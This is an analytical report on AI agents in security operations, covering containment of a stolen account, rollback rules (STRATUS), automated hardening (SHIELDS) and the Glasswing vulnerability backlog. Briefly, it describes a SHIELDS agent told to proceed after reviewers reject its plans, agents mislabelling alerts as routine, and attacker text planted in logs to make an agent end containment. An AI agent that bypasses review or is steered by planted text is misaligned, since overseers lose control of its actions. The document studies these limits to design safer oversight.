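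A mistake in such a rule can spread as fast as the protection does. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that mistook svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run many of its services, for a virus. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) reports that computers running one version of Windows XP restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections. Companies that used McAfee's central management tool seem to have received the bad update faster, and they couldn't use the tool to reverse it because the affected machines were offline.

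Someone generally had to go to each machine, start it in a restricted mode and copy the fix onto it, along with the Windows file if it was missing. One administrator found a way to do this remotely, but it worked only on machines that still had the file. Bruneau received reports of networks with thousands of machines down and of organisations that had to close until they repaired their machines.

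McAfee estimated that the update had affected 0.5% of its corporate customers, according to eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. The affected customers included police forces and hospitals. Prince (2010) reported that day in *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island had turned away patients without traumatic injuries. McAfee withdrew the update from its corporate servers within about five hours of releasing it, according to a company statement reproduced by Krebs on Security (2010), but this did not repair machines that had already installed it.

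An action is reversible in practice only if it leaves the means of reversing it intact. Quarantine is supposed to be one of the safest things a security program can do, because the file still exists. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* explains that users could restore svchost.exe from quarantine once they had installed the correction, but the computer had to be working well enough for them to do both.

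### How long a person has

Having a person check each alarm first would prevent many of these mistakes, but attackers can use the delay. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that breakout time, the period between an attacker's first access and their move to another system, averaged 29 minutes in criminal intrusions during 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion the attacker began copying data out within four minutes, as Salivio (2026) reports in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*. An analyst who took 30 minutes to investigate, Elastic's old figure, would finish about when the average attacker reached a second machine.

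Often one criminal group breaks in and a second uses the access, for instance to install ransomware, which locks a victim's data until they pay. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). Google Cloud (2026) concludes from this that triage at human speed is obsolete.

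That is too strong, because the 22 seconds don't measure how soon the second group does damage. According to Kutscher, the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original infection, so the second group has working access almost at once. Google and CrowdStrike also sell security products. Still, a company that used to have a working day to deal with a minor malware alert can no longer count on having that long, and Kutscher reasonably advises treating such alerts as urgent.

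Many attacks go unnoticed for much longer than any approval would take. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, attackers went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Organisations found the first evidence themselves only 52% of the time. Automatic containment can't start until something raises an alert, so better detection would have helped the victims of these long-unnoticed attacks more than a faster response.

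Quick containment can be a mistake in a spying case that has run for months. Isolating the first machine warns the attacker before the team knows which other machines they control, so a person may want to decide when to act. This argument is much weaker for ransomware, where every machine the attacker reaches adds to the damage.

### A stolen account

Suppose an accountant at the online shop installs malware disguised as a browser update. It copies the accountant's password and session cookies, the small files that a browser presents to show that the user has already logged in. Kutscher reports that attackers now collect such cookies to get around normal sign-in defences. That night, an agent that reads the shop's security records sees the following:

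- At 2:10, the sign-in service records the account in use from a country where the accountant has never worked.
- At 2:13, the accountant's laptop connects to the file server and lists every shared folder.
- At 2:16, the same account logs in to a warehouse computer, where a program starts reading stored passwords.

Each of these events could be innocent. The accountant may be travelling, a backup program may be listing the folders, and a technician may be testing the warehouse computer. Together, the events are hard to explain except as an attack. They come from three separate records, so a fault in one record couldn't have produced the whole pattern.

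The agent ends all the account's sessions, which makes the stolen cookies useless. The attacker also has the password, so the agent blocks new sign-ins. It then isolates the laptop and the warehouse computer, because malware on them may have its own connection to the attacker. It leaves both machines on, since turning them off would erase evidence in memory. Finally, it wakes the engineer on call and hands over the records and a list of what it has done.

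| Action | Who decides | How to undo it after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| End the account's sessions | Agent | The accountant signs in again |
| Block new sign-ins | Agent | The engineer lifts the block |
| Isolate the two computers | Agent | The engineer reconnects them through the security team's own link |
| Isolate the file server | Engineer | Reconnect it; the whole office loses its files until then |
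| Delete the account | Engineer | Create a new one and restore its permissions and files, as far as possible |
| Rebuild a computer or server | Engineer | Restore a backup, if a good one exists; evidence on the old disk may be lost |

The agent can impose the first three measures but can't lift them. If it could, an attacker might plant text in a log to make it conclude that the incident was over. But an innocent accountant also stays locked out until the engineer answers, so this arrangement needs someone on call who responds reliably.

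The agent also has no power over the engineer's account, the sign-in service or the link to isolated machines. Blocking any of these would repeat McAfee's problem, where the mistake disabled the tool needed to correct it.

Finding out how the malware got in, changing the stolen passwords and cleaning the machines are all remediation. They can go through the usual fixer and approver, because containment has removed most of the urgency.

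### What a false alarm would cost

The division in the table depends on how much harm a mistaken action would do. If the agent is right about an alarm with probability p, the expected harm from acting on it wrongly is roughly:

Expected harm = (1 − p) × n × c × t

Here n is the number of systems the action affects, c is the cost of losing one of them for an hour, and t is the number of hours until someone restores it.

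Suppose the agent is 80% sure and isolates the accountant's laptop for half an hour, at a cost of $50 an hour in lost work. The expected harm is 0.2 × 1 employee × $50 an hour × 0.5 hours, or $5. If 200 such employees depend on the file server during the day, losing it costs $10,000 an hour, so isolating it for half an hour has an expected harm of $1,000. Rebuilding it over ten hours raises this to $20,000. At the same 80% confidence, only isolating the laptop has an expected harm low enough for the agent to act without asking. At 2:20 in the morning, with the office empty, the expected harm of isolating the file server might be low enough too.

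The formula accounts for reversibility through t, since an action is less reversible the longer it takes to undo. If an action destroys the only copy of something, t has no limit, and no realistic level of confidence would justify letting the agent act by itself.

p should come from checking past alarms, because an agent's claim to be 80% sure may be unreliable. Real attacks are rare among alerts, which makes p lower than people expect. Suppose a company gets 2,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks. An agent that recognises 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless alerts will raise about 29 alarms, about 20 of them false, so fewer than a third are real. The company might tolerate isolating 29 laptops a day, but probably not 29 servers.

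It is easy to underestimate how many systems the same mistake could affect before someone notices it. Each copy of McAfee's program quarantined one file on one computer, but thousands of copies made the same mistake that day. A company can limit the damage by letting its agents together isolate no more than, say, five machines an hour without a person's approval. The limit also restricts an attacker who fakes an attack to make the agents isolate machines the company needs. But ransomware may spread to 50 machines in that hour, so the engineer has to be able to raise the limit quickly.

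A conventional program should enforce these limits. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes one such design, for repairing services made of many small programs. A read-only agent diagnoses the fault, and another agent proposes a repair using only seven permitted types of action. A conventional program checks the scope and type of each action before it runs, so the design doesn't depend on trusting the agent. An agent could still choose a permitted action that does no good, or apply it to the wrong service.

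### Undoing a failed action

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule for what an agent should do when its response makes things worse. The STRATUS system uses four agents to respond to failures in cloud services, such as crashed programs and wrong settings. One agent detects the failure and another diagnoses it, and both have read-only access. A third tries to get the service working again, and a fourth undoes the attempt if it fails.

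The rule relies on a severity score for the state of the whole system:

Severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a total outage counts as infinitely severe. Before acting, the third agent records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

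In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, severity starts at 15, rises to 22 while the agent shuts a program down to update it, and falls to 11 when the program restarts. Under the rule, this change stays because the final score is below 15. In another example, the agent installs a faulty version and severity ends at 30, so the change is undone and severity returns to 15.

From this, Chen and colleagues prove that severity at the end of an attempt is never higher than it was when the failure was first detected. They reason one attempt at a time, since each attempt either leaves severity no higher or returns the system to its previous state. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing works perfectly. To make the second assumption more plausible, STRATUS blocks any action it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a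 backup volume instead of deleting it.

In tests, STRATUS did much better when it could undo a failed repair before trying again. Using GPT-4o, it solved 9 of 13 problems in a simulated cloud, compared with 3 when it retried without undoing and 2 when it had only one attempt. The sample is small, and GPT-4o is now an old model that may have needed more retries than a current one would.

STRATUS solved half of a second set of 18 problems, but in eight problems it relied on the simulated fault disappearing when it restarted the affected program. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix a real fault such as a wrong setting.

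The guarantee also covers only the system's state between attempts, not what customers experience during one. If severity reaches 30 for ten minutes before the undo agent steps in, customers get worse service for those ten minutes. No agent can recall an email that the system sent in the meantime, and Chen and colleagues accept that perfect undo is still not possible where outside systems are involved.

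The rule would need a different score for security incidents. When the shop's agent isolates a computer, the number of unhealthy machines goes up. Under the STRATUS formula, this could count as making things worse, in which case the undo agent would reconnect the computer to the attacker. A score for live attacks would have to include how many accounts and machines the attacker can still use, which is much harder to measure than whether a program is running.

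Companies can test automatic undo before they depend on it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) suggests running an agent through a mix of harmful and harmless changes. In its hypothetical example, the system undoes 18 of 20 harmful changes (90%) and 2 of 20 harmless ones (10%). These two rates are useful, but the overall undo rate of 50% is not, because it combines correct and mistaken reversals.

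### Repairing a program during an attack

An agent that can isolate a machine in seconds might also repair the program under attack just as quickly, which would avoid taking it offline. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse et al., 2026) discusses this old idea of self-healing systems and why security makes it difficult. Restarting a program is often enough after an ordinary failure, but after an attack the program also has to be in a correct and consistent state.

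A repair can therefore be worse than a crash. Suppose the shop's refund program checks whether the user is allowed to issue refunds, and an attacker finds a request that crashes the check. The program stops, and nobody can issue refunds. An agent trying to restore service might make the program skip the check whenever it crashes. That would clear the alert and let customers get their refunds, but it would also let anyone who sends the attacker's request issue refunds without permission.

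Ciocarlie and colleagues believe that AI agents can be fast enough to act during an attack and can work out a repair for the particular program. They infer this from the agents' general abilities and don't test it. The need for speed is a better argument for containment than for repair. The shop's agent could turn off refunds until morning, which would make some customers wait a few hours but requires no understanding of the code. Judging whether a repair has left the program in a safe state does require that understanding, which agents often lack when they patch the site of a crash instead of its cause.

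Results from STRATUS also suggest that an agent can often restore service without a full diagnosis. The version that solved 9 of 13 failures named the root cause only 34.6% of the time on a separate set of 26 problems. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the problems differ. Chen and colleagues also point out that moving work off a faulty machine doesn't require knowing which part has failed.

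### How far current systems let agents act

*SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) lets its agents change a system directly, although they fix weak settings rather than respond to live attacks. The agents change settings on Linux servers that must meet a US military standard to make them harder to attack, a process called hardening. A conventional scanner lists the settings that break the rules. A triage agent decides which findings are safe to automate, a second agent proposes a fix, and two others review the fix's quality and its risk to the system. If both approve, the second agent makes the change and the scanner checks that setting again.

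Before findings reach the triage agent, a fixed filter removes those about disk partitions and file systems, because a mistake there could lose data or leave the machine unable to start. This is the simplest form of the reversibility criterion, and it doesn't depend on a language model's output.

Hamara and colleagues tested six models on three virtual machines. The best run fixed 110 of 150 findings, but the same model fixed only 4 of 13 on the smallest machine, perhaps because the larger ones had more of the easy findings, such as wrong file permissions. The scanner that found each problem also confirmed the repair, so a pass means only that the setting now satisfies the rule. The repair could still have broken programs on the server.

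The approval step is weak because the fixing agent's instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, are to "proceed with your best plan" if the reviewers reject three plans. The agent is also instructed not to block remote access to the server, the mistake that would make a bad change hardest to reverse, but this too is only an instruction. The paper leaves a formal way to roll back changes for future work. These weaknesses did no damage in the tests because every run began from a clean copy of the machine. On a real server, the risk would rarely be justified, because a weak setting that has been there for months can usually wait a day for a person to approve the change.

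*Agentic VM* (Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a far more cautious system. Its agents read the output of vulnerability scanners, rank the findings and recommend what to do. They don't carry out the recommendations themselves, and a person has to approve any action that is destructive or affects production. In the largest test, merging duplicates reduced 3,983 findings to 155, and a fixed severity threshold reduced those to 82. Conventional rules rank the findings, while a language model writes most of the advice.

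In another test, AgenticVM matched the correct triage decisions only about 30% of the time. Arifin and colleagues caution that the figure is mainly useful for comparing versions of their system. Even so, a rate this low is a good reason not to connect AgenticVM's recommendations directly to a tool that carries them out.

The design company Figma uses agents on real security alerts. According to InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security*, the agents search past alerts, query records from more than 100 sources and prepare code changes. The engineers built the controls into the tools instead of relying on prompts, and the agents' code changes start as drafts. Figma reports that its team resolves complex alerts about 70% faster. Calls to on-call engineers fell by 20% because the agents lower the severity of some alerts.

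Lowering an alert's severity can do harm even though it changes nothing on any server. If the shop's agent had marked the 2:10 sign-in as routine travel, no one would have woken up. The harm would have grown for as long as the attacker stayed unnoticed, and nothing obvious would have prompted anyone to correct the mistake. Figma's agents also learn from past alerts, so one wrong dismissal could make the next more likely. A team can check for such mistakes by having a person reread a random sample of the downgraded alerts each week.

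TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency transactions, has gone furthest in combining the roles. Its *Scaling Security in the Age of AI, Part 2* describes one agent that investigates an alert, diagnoses the problem and repairs it, and in some workflows closes the alert without asking anyone. The agent can also approve code changes that fit well-understood, low-risk patterns, and it sends all others to a person. How safe this is depends on who decides which changes qualify. If engineers write the list and ordinary software enforces it, the agent acts with prior approval, much as an antivirus program does. If the agent decides which changes fit, a single misjudgement can pass through diagnosis, repair and approval without anyone else seeing it.

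## Weighing the delay against the errors caught

If an agent waits for a check before repairing a vulnerability, the check may catch a bad fix, but the vulnerability stays open in the meantime. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many bad fixes the check catches, how much harm they would have done, and how likely an attack is during the wait.

The case for combining detection and remediation is strongest when fixes pile up awaiting review. If four in five of an agent's fixes are good, a queue of 100 delays about 80 good fixes so that a checker can catch some of the 20 bad ones. The harm from this delay is easy to overlook, because a bad fix that takes the shop offline leads to an investigation, while a good fix's three-week wait in a queue leads to one only if an attacker gets in first. Organisations may therefore ask for more checking than is good for them.

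### The Glasswing backlog

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which started in April 2026, shows how long such a queue can get. Anthropic gives partner organisations its Mythos model and also searches open-source projects itself. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 281 projects, who had fixed 97 of them, or 6%, according to dashboard text quoted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes, or 12%. Although the share fixed had doubled, the number of reports without a fix had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between those dates, Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week, while maintainers released about 23 fixes a week.

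VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, gives much lower numbers. It counts entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings.

| Date in 2026 | Patched, on the dashboard | Marked fixed, in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 97 | 27 |
| Early September | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 629 | 217 |

The May ledger count comes from VulnCheck (2026), and the September row comes from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is unfair because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of those findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the dashboard counts every fix maintainers have released, even if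 they never answered the report. But reports are arriving much faster than fixes on either count.

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the small number of fixes: most reports were recent, maintainers sometimes fixed a fault without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number "weird" and complained that Anthropic had published too little to explain it. The first reason is now much weaker, because many of the May reports are well past the usual 90 days.

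The best evidence for combining the detection and remediation roles comes from companies that fix their own code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security's public beta, customers used a Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a similar effort inside Anthropic. Anthropic attributes the customers' speed largely to ownership, since a company can change its own code without first persuading a volunteer maintainer. This supports keeping both roles in one organisation more than it supports letting an agent approve its own fix, because Claude Security's customers still have a person approve each patch.

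Much of the open-source queue also builds up before anyone writes a fix. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human validation as the bottleneck. By October, people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers directly and may include false positives.

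Those false positives can be numerous. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 of the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). An agent allowed to repair everything it reported would have changed curl at least 19 times for no security benefit.

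Anthropic combines finding flaws with drafting fixes, but leaves the decision to the maintainer. When its tools produce a candidate patch, Anthropic attaches it to the report, labels its origin and offers to help turn it into a proper fix. This saves the maintainer some work, but a maintainer who can't keep up with reports may not be able to keep up with patches either.

Companies that install other people's patches also have a growing queue. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker counted slightly fewer, and put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cited a forecast of roughly 66,000 for the year. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the growth to searching for vulnerabilities with AI. Glasswing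 accounts for only about 0.5% of the year's entries, so the rest would have been added without it.

### How soon attackers come

Attackers use very few of these vulnerabilities. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 that were first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the vulnerabilities published in those months. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023 and has fallen because publication has grown faster than exploitation. Attackers don't seem to prefer AI-discovered vulnerabilities, and had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. For most vulnerabilities, then, a week's delay does almost no harm.

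Attackers were already exploiting 23% of Garrity's 495 exploited vulnerabilities on or before the day of publication. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) reports a median of 272 days for 1,656 vulnerabilities listed by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. However, the security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*), compared with 23% in Heaton's data.

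These figures probably differ because they cover different vulnerabilities. CISA started its list in 2021 and has added many old flaws, which lengthens the median, while Rapid7's figure covers three recent months. Both figures are limited to vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, and a manager with a new report doesn't yet know whether the vulnerability it describes belongs to that group.

Attackers are also using AI agents now. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a campaign in early 2026 that used AI tools to scan 2,516 FortiGate network devices in 106 countries and compromised more than 600. Application Security Standards' *AI Attack Server Exposed* reports that Google's threat researchers found a server on which several agents discovered and exploited vulnerabilities without human intervention.

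It is less clear how much this has shortened the time available for a check. Garrity found about 200 vulnerabilities with known exploitation within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the figures for 2025 (194) and 2024 (196). But that data ends in June, and attackers have had better models since then.

A check also adds to delays that are already long. Moody's found that companies take a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that at 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of open serious flaws were more than 90 days old. This snapshot exaggerates slowness because flaws that firms fix quickly drop out of it. Still, a company that takes 87 days to install a patch would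 gain more by shortening that period than by skipping a five-day check.

### A break-even rule

Suppose the online shop's agent has written a fix, and the shop can either install it now or have an independent checker examine it first. The fix is bad with probability q, and the checker catches a share d of bad fixes, so the check stops a bad fix with probability q·d. If installing a bad fix does damage H, the check prevents q·d·H of damage on average.

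Now let λ (lambda) be the chance per day that an attacker exploits the vulnerability at this shop. If the check adds T days, the chance of an attack during the wait is roughly λ·T. If an attack costs L, the delay costs λ·T·L on average. The check is worthwhile when:

q·d·H > λ·T·L

The two cases below use invented values and differ only in λ. In both, q is 0.2, close to the share of wrong fixes that Team Atlanta found, and d is 0.6. A bad fix costs $50,000, a successful attack costs $1 million, and the check takes five days.

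| | Quiet vulnerability | Vulnerability under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Daily chance of exploitation, λ | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Average saving from the check | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Average cost of the delay | $2,500 | $250,000 |
| Longest check that pays for itself | 12 days | About 3 hours |

The shop should check the fix for the quiet vulnerability and, on these numbers, install the other fix at once. The two choices break even at a λ of 0.0012, or about one chance in 800 each day. Few teams can estimate λ that precisely, but teams can often tell which of the two cases a vulnerability is closer to.

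The rule slightly overstates the harm of waiting. Five days at 5% a day give a 23% chance of an attack, not 25%, because the first attack can happen only once. Delay also does no harm if the fix wouldn't have closed the vulnerability. But the rule also leaves out two drawbacks of checking, the checker's wages and the good fixes that the checker wrongly rejects, which can matter a lot with a poor checker.

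### Why the exploited share is not λ

The formula's λ is a daily rate, and VulnCheck's 1.4% is not. If the shop spread the 1.4% evenly over a year, λ would be about 0.00004, a five-day delay would cost about $190, and the shop would run the check. If it used 1.4% directly as λ, the calculated cost would be $70,000, and it would skip the check.

Both uses are wrong. The 1.4% is a ratio of two different groups, since many of the vulnerabilities that attackers began exploiting in early 2026 dated from earlier years. VulnCheck (2026) also followed a single group, the vulnerabilities published in 2025, and found that attackers had exploited about 1% of them by the end of that year. Even this figure counts exploitation of any victim, while λ is the risk to one shop. That risk may be lower if the shop has the vulnerable feature turned off, or higher if it is the kind of target attackers look for.

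An average also hides big differences between vulnerabilities. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, found that exploitation is concentrated in a small subset, and they recommend setting priorities by the likelihood of exploitation, exposure and possible damage. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, likewise argues that severity scores aren't enough. In the rule, severity mostly helps the shop estimate L, while exploitation data and exposure help it estimate λ. CISA's current directive similarly calls for patching within as little as three days when there is evidence of exploitation or other signs of high risk, such as public exposure. A three-day deadline would rule out a five-day check in the urgent case.

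λ changes over time too. In Heaton's data, attackers began exploiting about 25 vulnerabilities for each day of the first week after publication, but only about one for each day between the second month and the end of the first year. A day's delay was therefore more than 20 times as risky in that first week. The cheapest time to check a fix is before anyone publishes the vulnerability or the patch, when most attackers don't know where to look.

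That private period is getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before Anthropic discloses a serious vulnerability from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027, and gives them 45 days for less serious ones. Anthropic explains that other models increasingly find the same bugs, so it no longer expects a vulnerability to stay secret for months. Consistent with this, PHP received three separate reports of one flaw within two weeks. A two-week repair and a five-day check fit into 30 days, but not if the report first sits unread for a month. Anthropic will still negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update.

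### An earlier model of when to patch

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, worked out a related trade-off long before AI agents. They asked how long an administrator should wait before installing a supplier's patch. As time passes, other users install the patch and discover its problems, so an administrator who has heard no complaints can trust it more. Meanwhile, the risk of an attack grows. The administrator should install the patch at the first moment when:

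chance of a bad patch × cost of recovering from it + cost of installing ≤ chance of a breach × cost of recovering from it

Beattie and colleagues examined 136 vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001. Suppliers had released patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Half of the problems were found within 17.5 days, though one took 500. Three of the revised patches were also faulty.

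In "Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime", Beattie and colleagues had no good data on the chance of a breach, which varies from site to site. They therefore looked for the points where the discovery of bad patches slowed down, and recommended installing patches after either 10 or 30 days. They acknowledge that, with only 20 bad patches, these points could partly be due to chance. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later developed an economic model of patching in large organisations that weighs confidentiality against availability.

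The 10- and 30-day results don't transfer well to an agent's fixes. Waiting helped because other people were testing the patch in the meantime, and Beattie and colleagues joke in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. If an agent writes a patch for the shop's own image uploader, nobody else will install it, so the shop would learn nothing by leaving it in a queue for ten days. The delay is justified only if someone uses the time to examine the patch. Ten days is also too long for a vulnerability that attackers start exploiting in the first week.

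### A failed fix behind a closed ticket

The $50,000 in the example covers the immediate damage from a bad fix, such as broken uploads. But if a fix leaves the vulnerability open and the agent closes the ticket, the shop may remove any temporary protection and not learn for months that it is still vulnerable.

If the mistake goes unnoticed for 200 days, the quiet vulnerability has about a 10% chance of being attacked in that time. This adds $100,000 to H and raises the check's average saving from $6,000 to $18,000. The vulnerability under attack would almost certainly be exploited within the 200 days, so H rises to about $1.05 million and the saving to $126,000. That is still less than the $250,000 cost of a five-day delay, but a check that took two and a half days would now break even.

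These figures assume that every bad fix leaves the vulnerability open. Many bad fixes break a feature instead, and customers usually notice that sooner, so the real value of H would be somewhere in between. The shop can also reduce this part of H without delaying the fix, by installing it but keeping the ticket open until someone other than the fixer has rerun the attack.

### One bad fix at many sites

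If a supplier's agent writes one fix for 1,000 shops, a bad fix harms all of them, but a delay also leaves all of them exposed. Both sides of the rule grow by the same factor, so the comparison between them stays the same. The checking work per shop falls, however, because one check serves every shop.

The harm may grow faster than the number of shops, though, because they all fail together. Suppose there are 1,000 shops, each fix has a 20% chance of being bad, and a repair team can restore 50 shops a day. If each shop has its own independently written fix, about 200 shops will fail and wait about two days on average, for a total of 400 shop-days of disruption. If all the shops share one fix, there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 fail. The average wait is then ten days, and the total is 10,000 shop-days. Averaged over good and bad releases, the shared fix causes 2,000 shop-days of disruption,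 five times as much as separate fixes.

McAfee's faulty update caused this kind of pile-up. A shared fix therefore deserves a more thorough check than a local one, or at least a staged release. But an attack can spread across shops in the same way, especially if it spreads automatically. L then rises too, so the supplier can't use the number of customers as a reason to wait indefinitely.

### Mitigating first and fixing later

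To avoid leaving the vulnerability open while it checks a fix, the shop can first take a reversible step that makes the attack harder. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends isolating affected systems on the network, restricting access and keeping detailed logs when an operator can't patch immediately. For a vulnerability in the image uploader, the simplest step is to turn off uploads.

This step resembles containment, except that the shop can take it before an attacker gets in. It helps only if it is quicker and safer than the fix, and a complicated filter for malicious images could have as many mistakes as a patch.

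In the earlier example of the vulnerability under attack, with the 200-day closed ticket, suppose turning off uploads costs the shop $5,000 a day in lost sales and prevents 90% of attacks. Over five days, the shop would lose $25,000 in sales and could expect to lose another $25,000 to the remaining attacks. The table compares the options.

| Option | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of bad fixes | Total |
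|---|---|---|---|
| Install now and close the ticket | $0 | $210,000 | $210,000 |
| Check for five days, then install | $250,000 | $84,000 | $334,000 |
| Turn off uploads, check, then install | $50,000 | $84,000 | $134,000 |
| Install now and check with the ticket open | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

With these invented numbers, checking first without protection is the worst choice, even though it catches 60% of the bad fixes. The last two options keep the independent check and cost far less. Installing first costs slightly less here because most fixes are good and start protecting the shop immediately. Turning off uploads becomes cheaper once the immediate damage from a bad fix exceeds about $167,000, and it is clearly better if a bad fix could destroy data that the shop can't restore.

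The calculation leaves out what happens after the checker rejects a fix. The agent has to write another, and uploads stay off until the new one is ready. If this takes a month, the lost sales reach $150,000 and someone will probably want to turn uploads back on. The shop should set a date for reviewing the shutdown when it first turns uploads off.

### What better agents change

A better fixer lowers q, which makes the check less valuable. If only 5% of fixes are bad, the five-day check of the quiet vulnerability saves $1,500 on average and costs $2,500, leaving aside closed tickets. That would favour letting the agent install its fix without waiting. But q depends on the kind of vulnerability, and error rates were far higher for the difficult ones that Mierczuk and colleagues chose, so a company shouldn't use the agent's average q for the hardest fixes.

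The value of d could rise or fall. A stronger checker catches more, but as obvious mistakes disappear, the remaining bad fixes will be harder to spot. Better attackers raise λ by exploiting published vulnerabilities faster and by finding unpublished ones independently. H may rise too if companies let agents install fixes on more machines at once.

T can change the most, because most of a five-day check is usually spent waiting for a person to become available. An independent program or agent could build and test the patched code in perhaps an hour. Suppose better agents reduce q to 0.05 but also help attackers, so that λ for the quiet vulnerability rises tenfold to 0.005. Either check would then save $1,500, but the five-day check would cost $25,000 and the one-hour check about $210.

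A quick check will often catch fewer bad fixes than a slow one, but even if it caught only 30% of them, it would save $750, more than three times the cost of the delay. A joined agent's main advantage over a separate checker is speed, and that advantage is small when a check takes only an hour.

Fixes that need human review should be queued according to λ and L. If ten fixes are waiting and each review takes half an hour, the last one waits four and a half hours before its review begins. At the earlier values of λ and L, moving a vulnerability under attack from last to first saves an expected $9,000 or so, while delaying the other nine, which are not under attack, by half an hour each costs less than $100 in total. Someone other than the finder should set the order. In Garrity's September count of findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% as critical or high,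 and the maintainers 51.3%.
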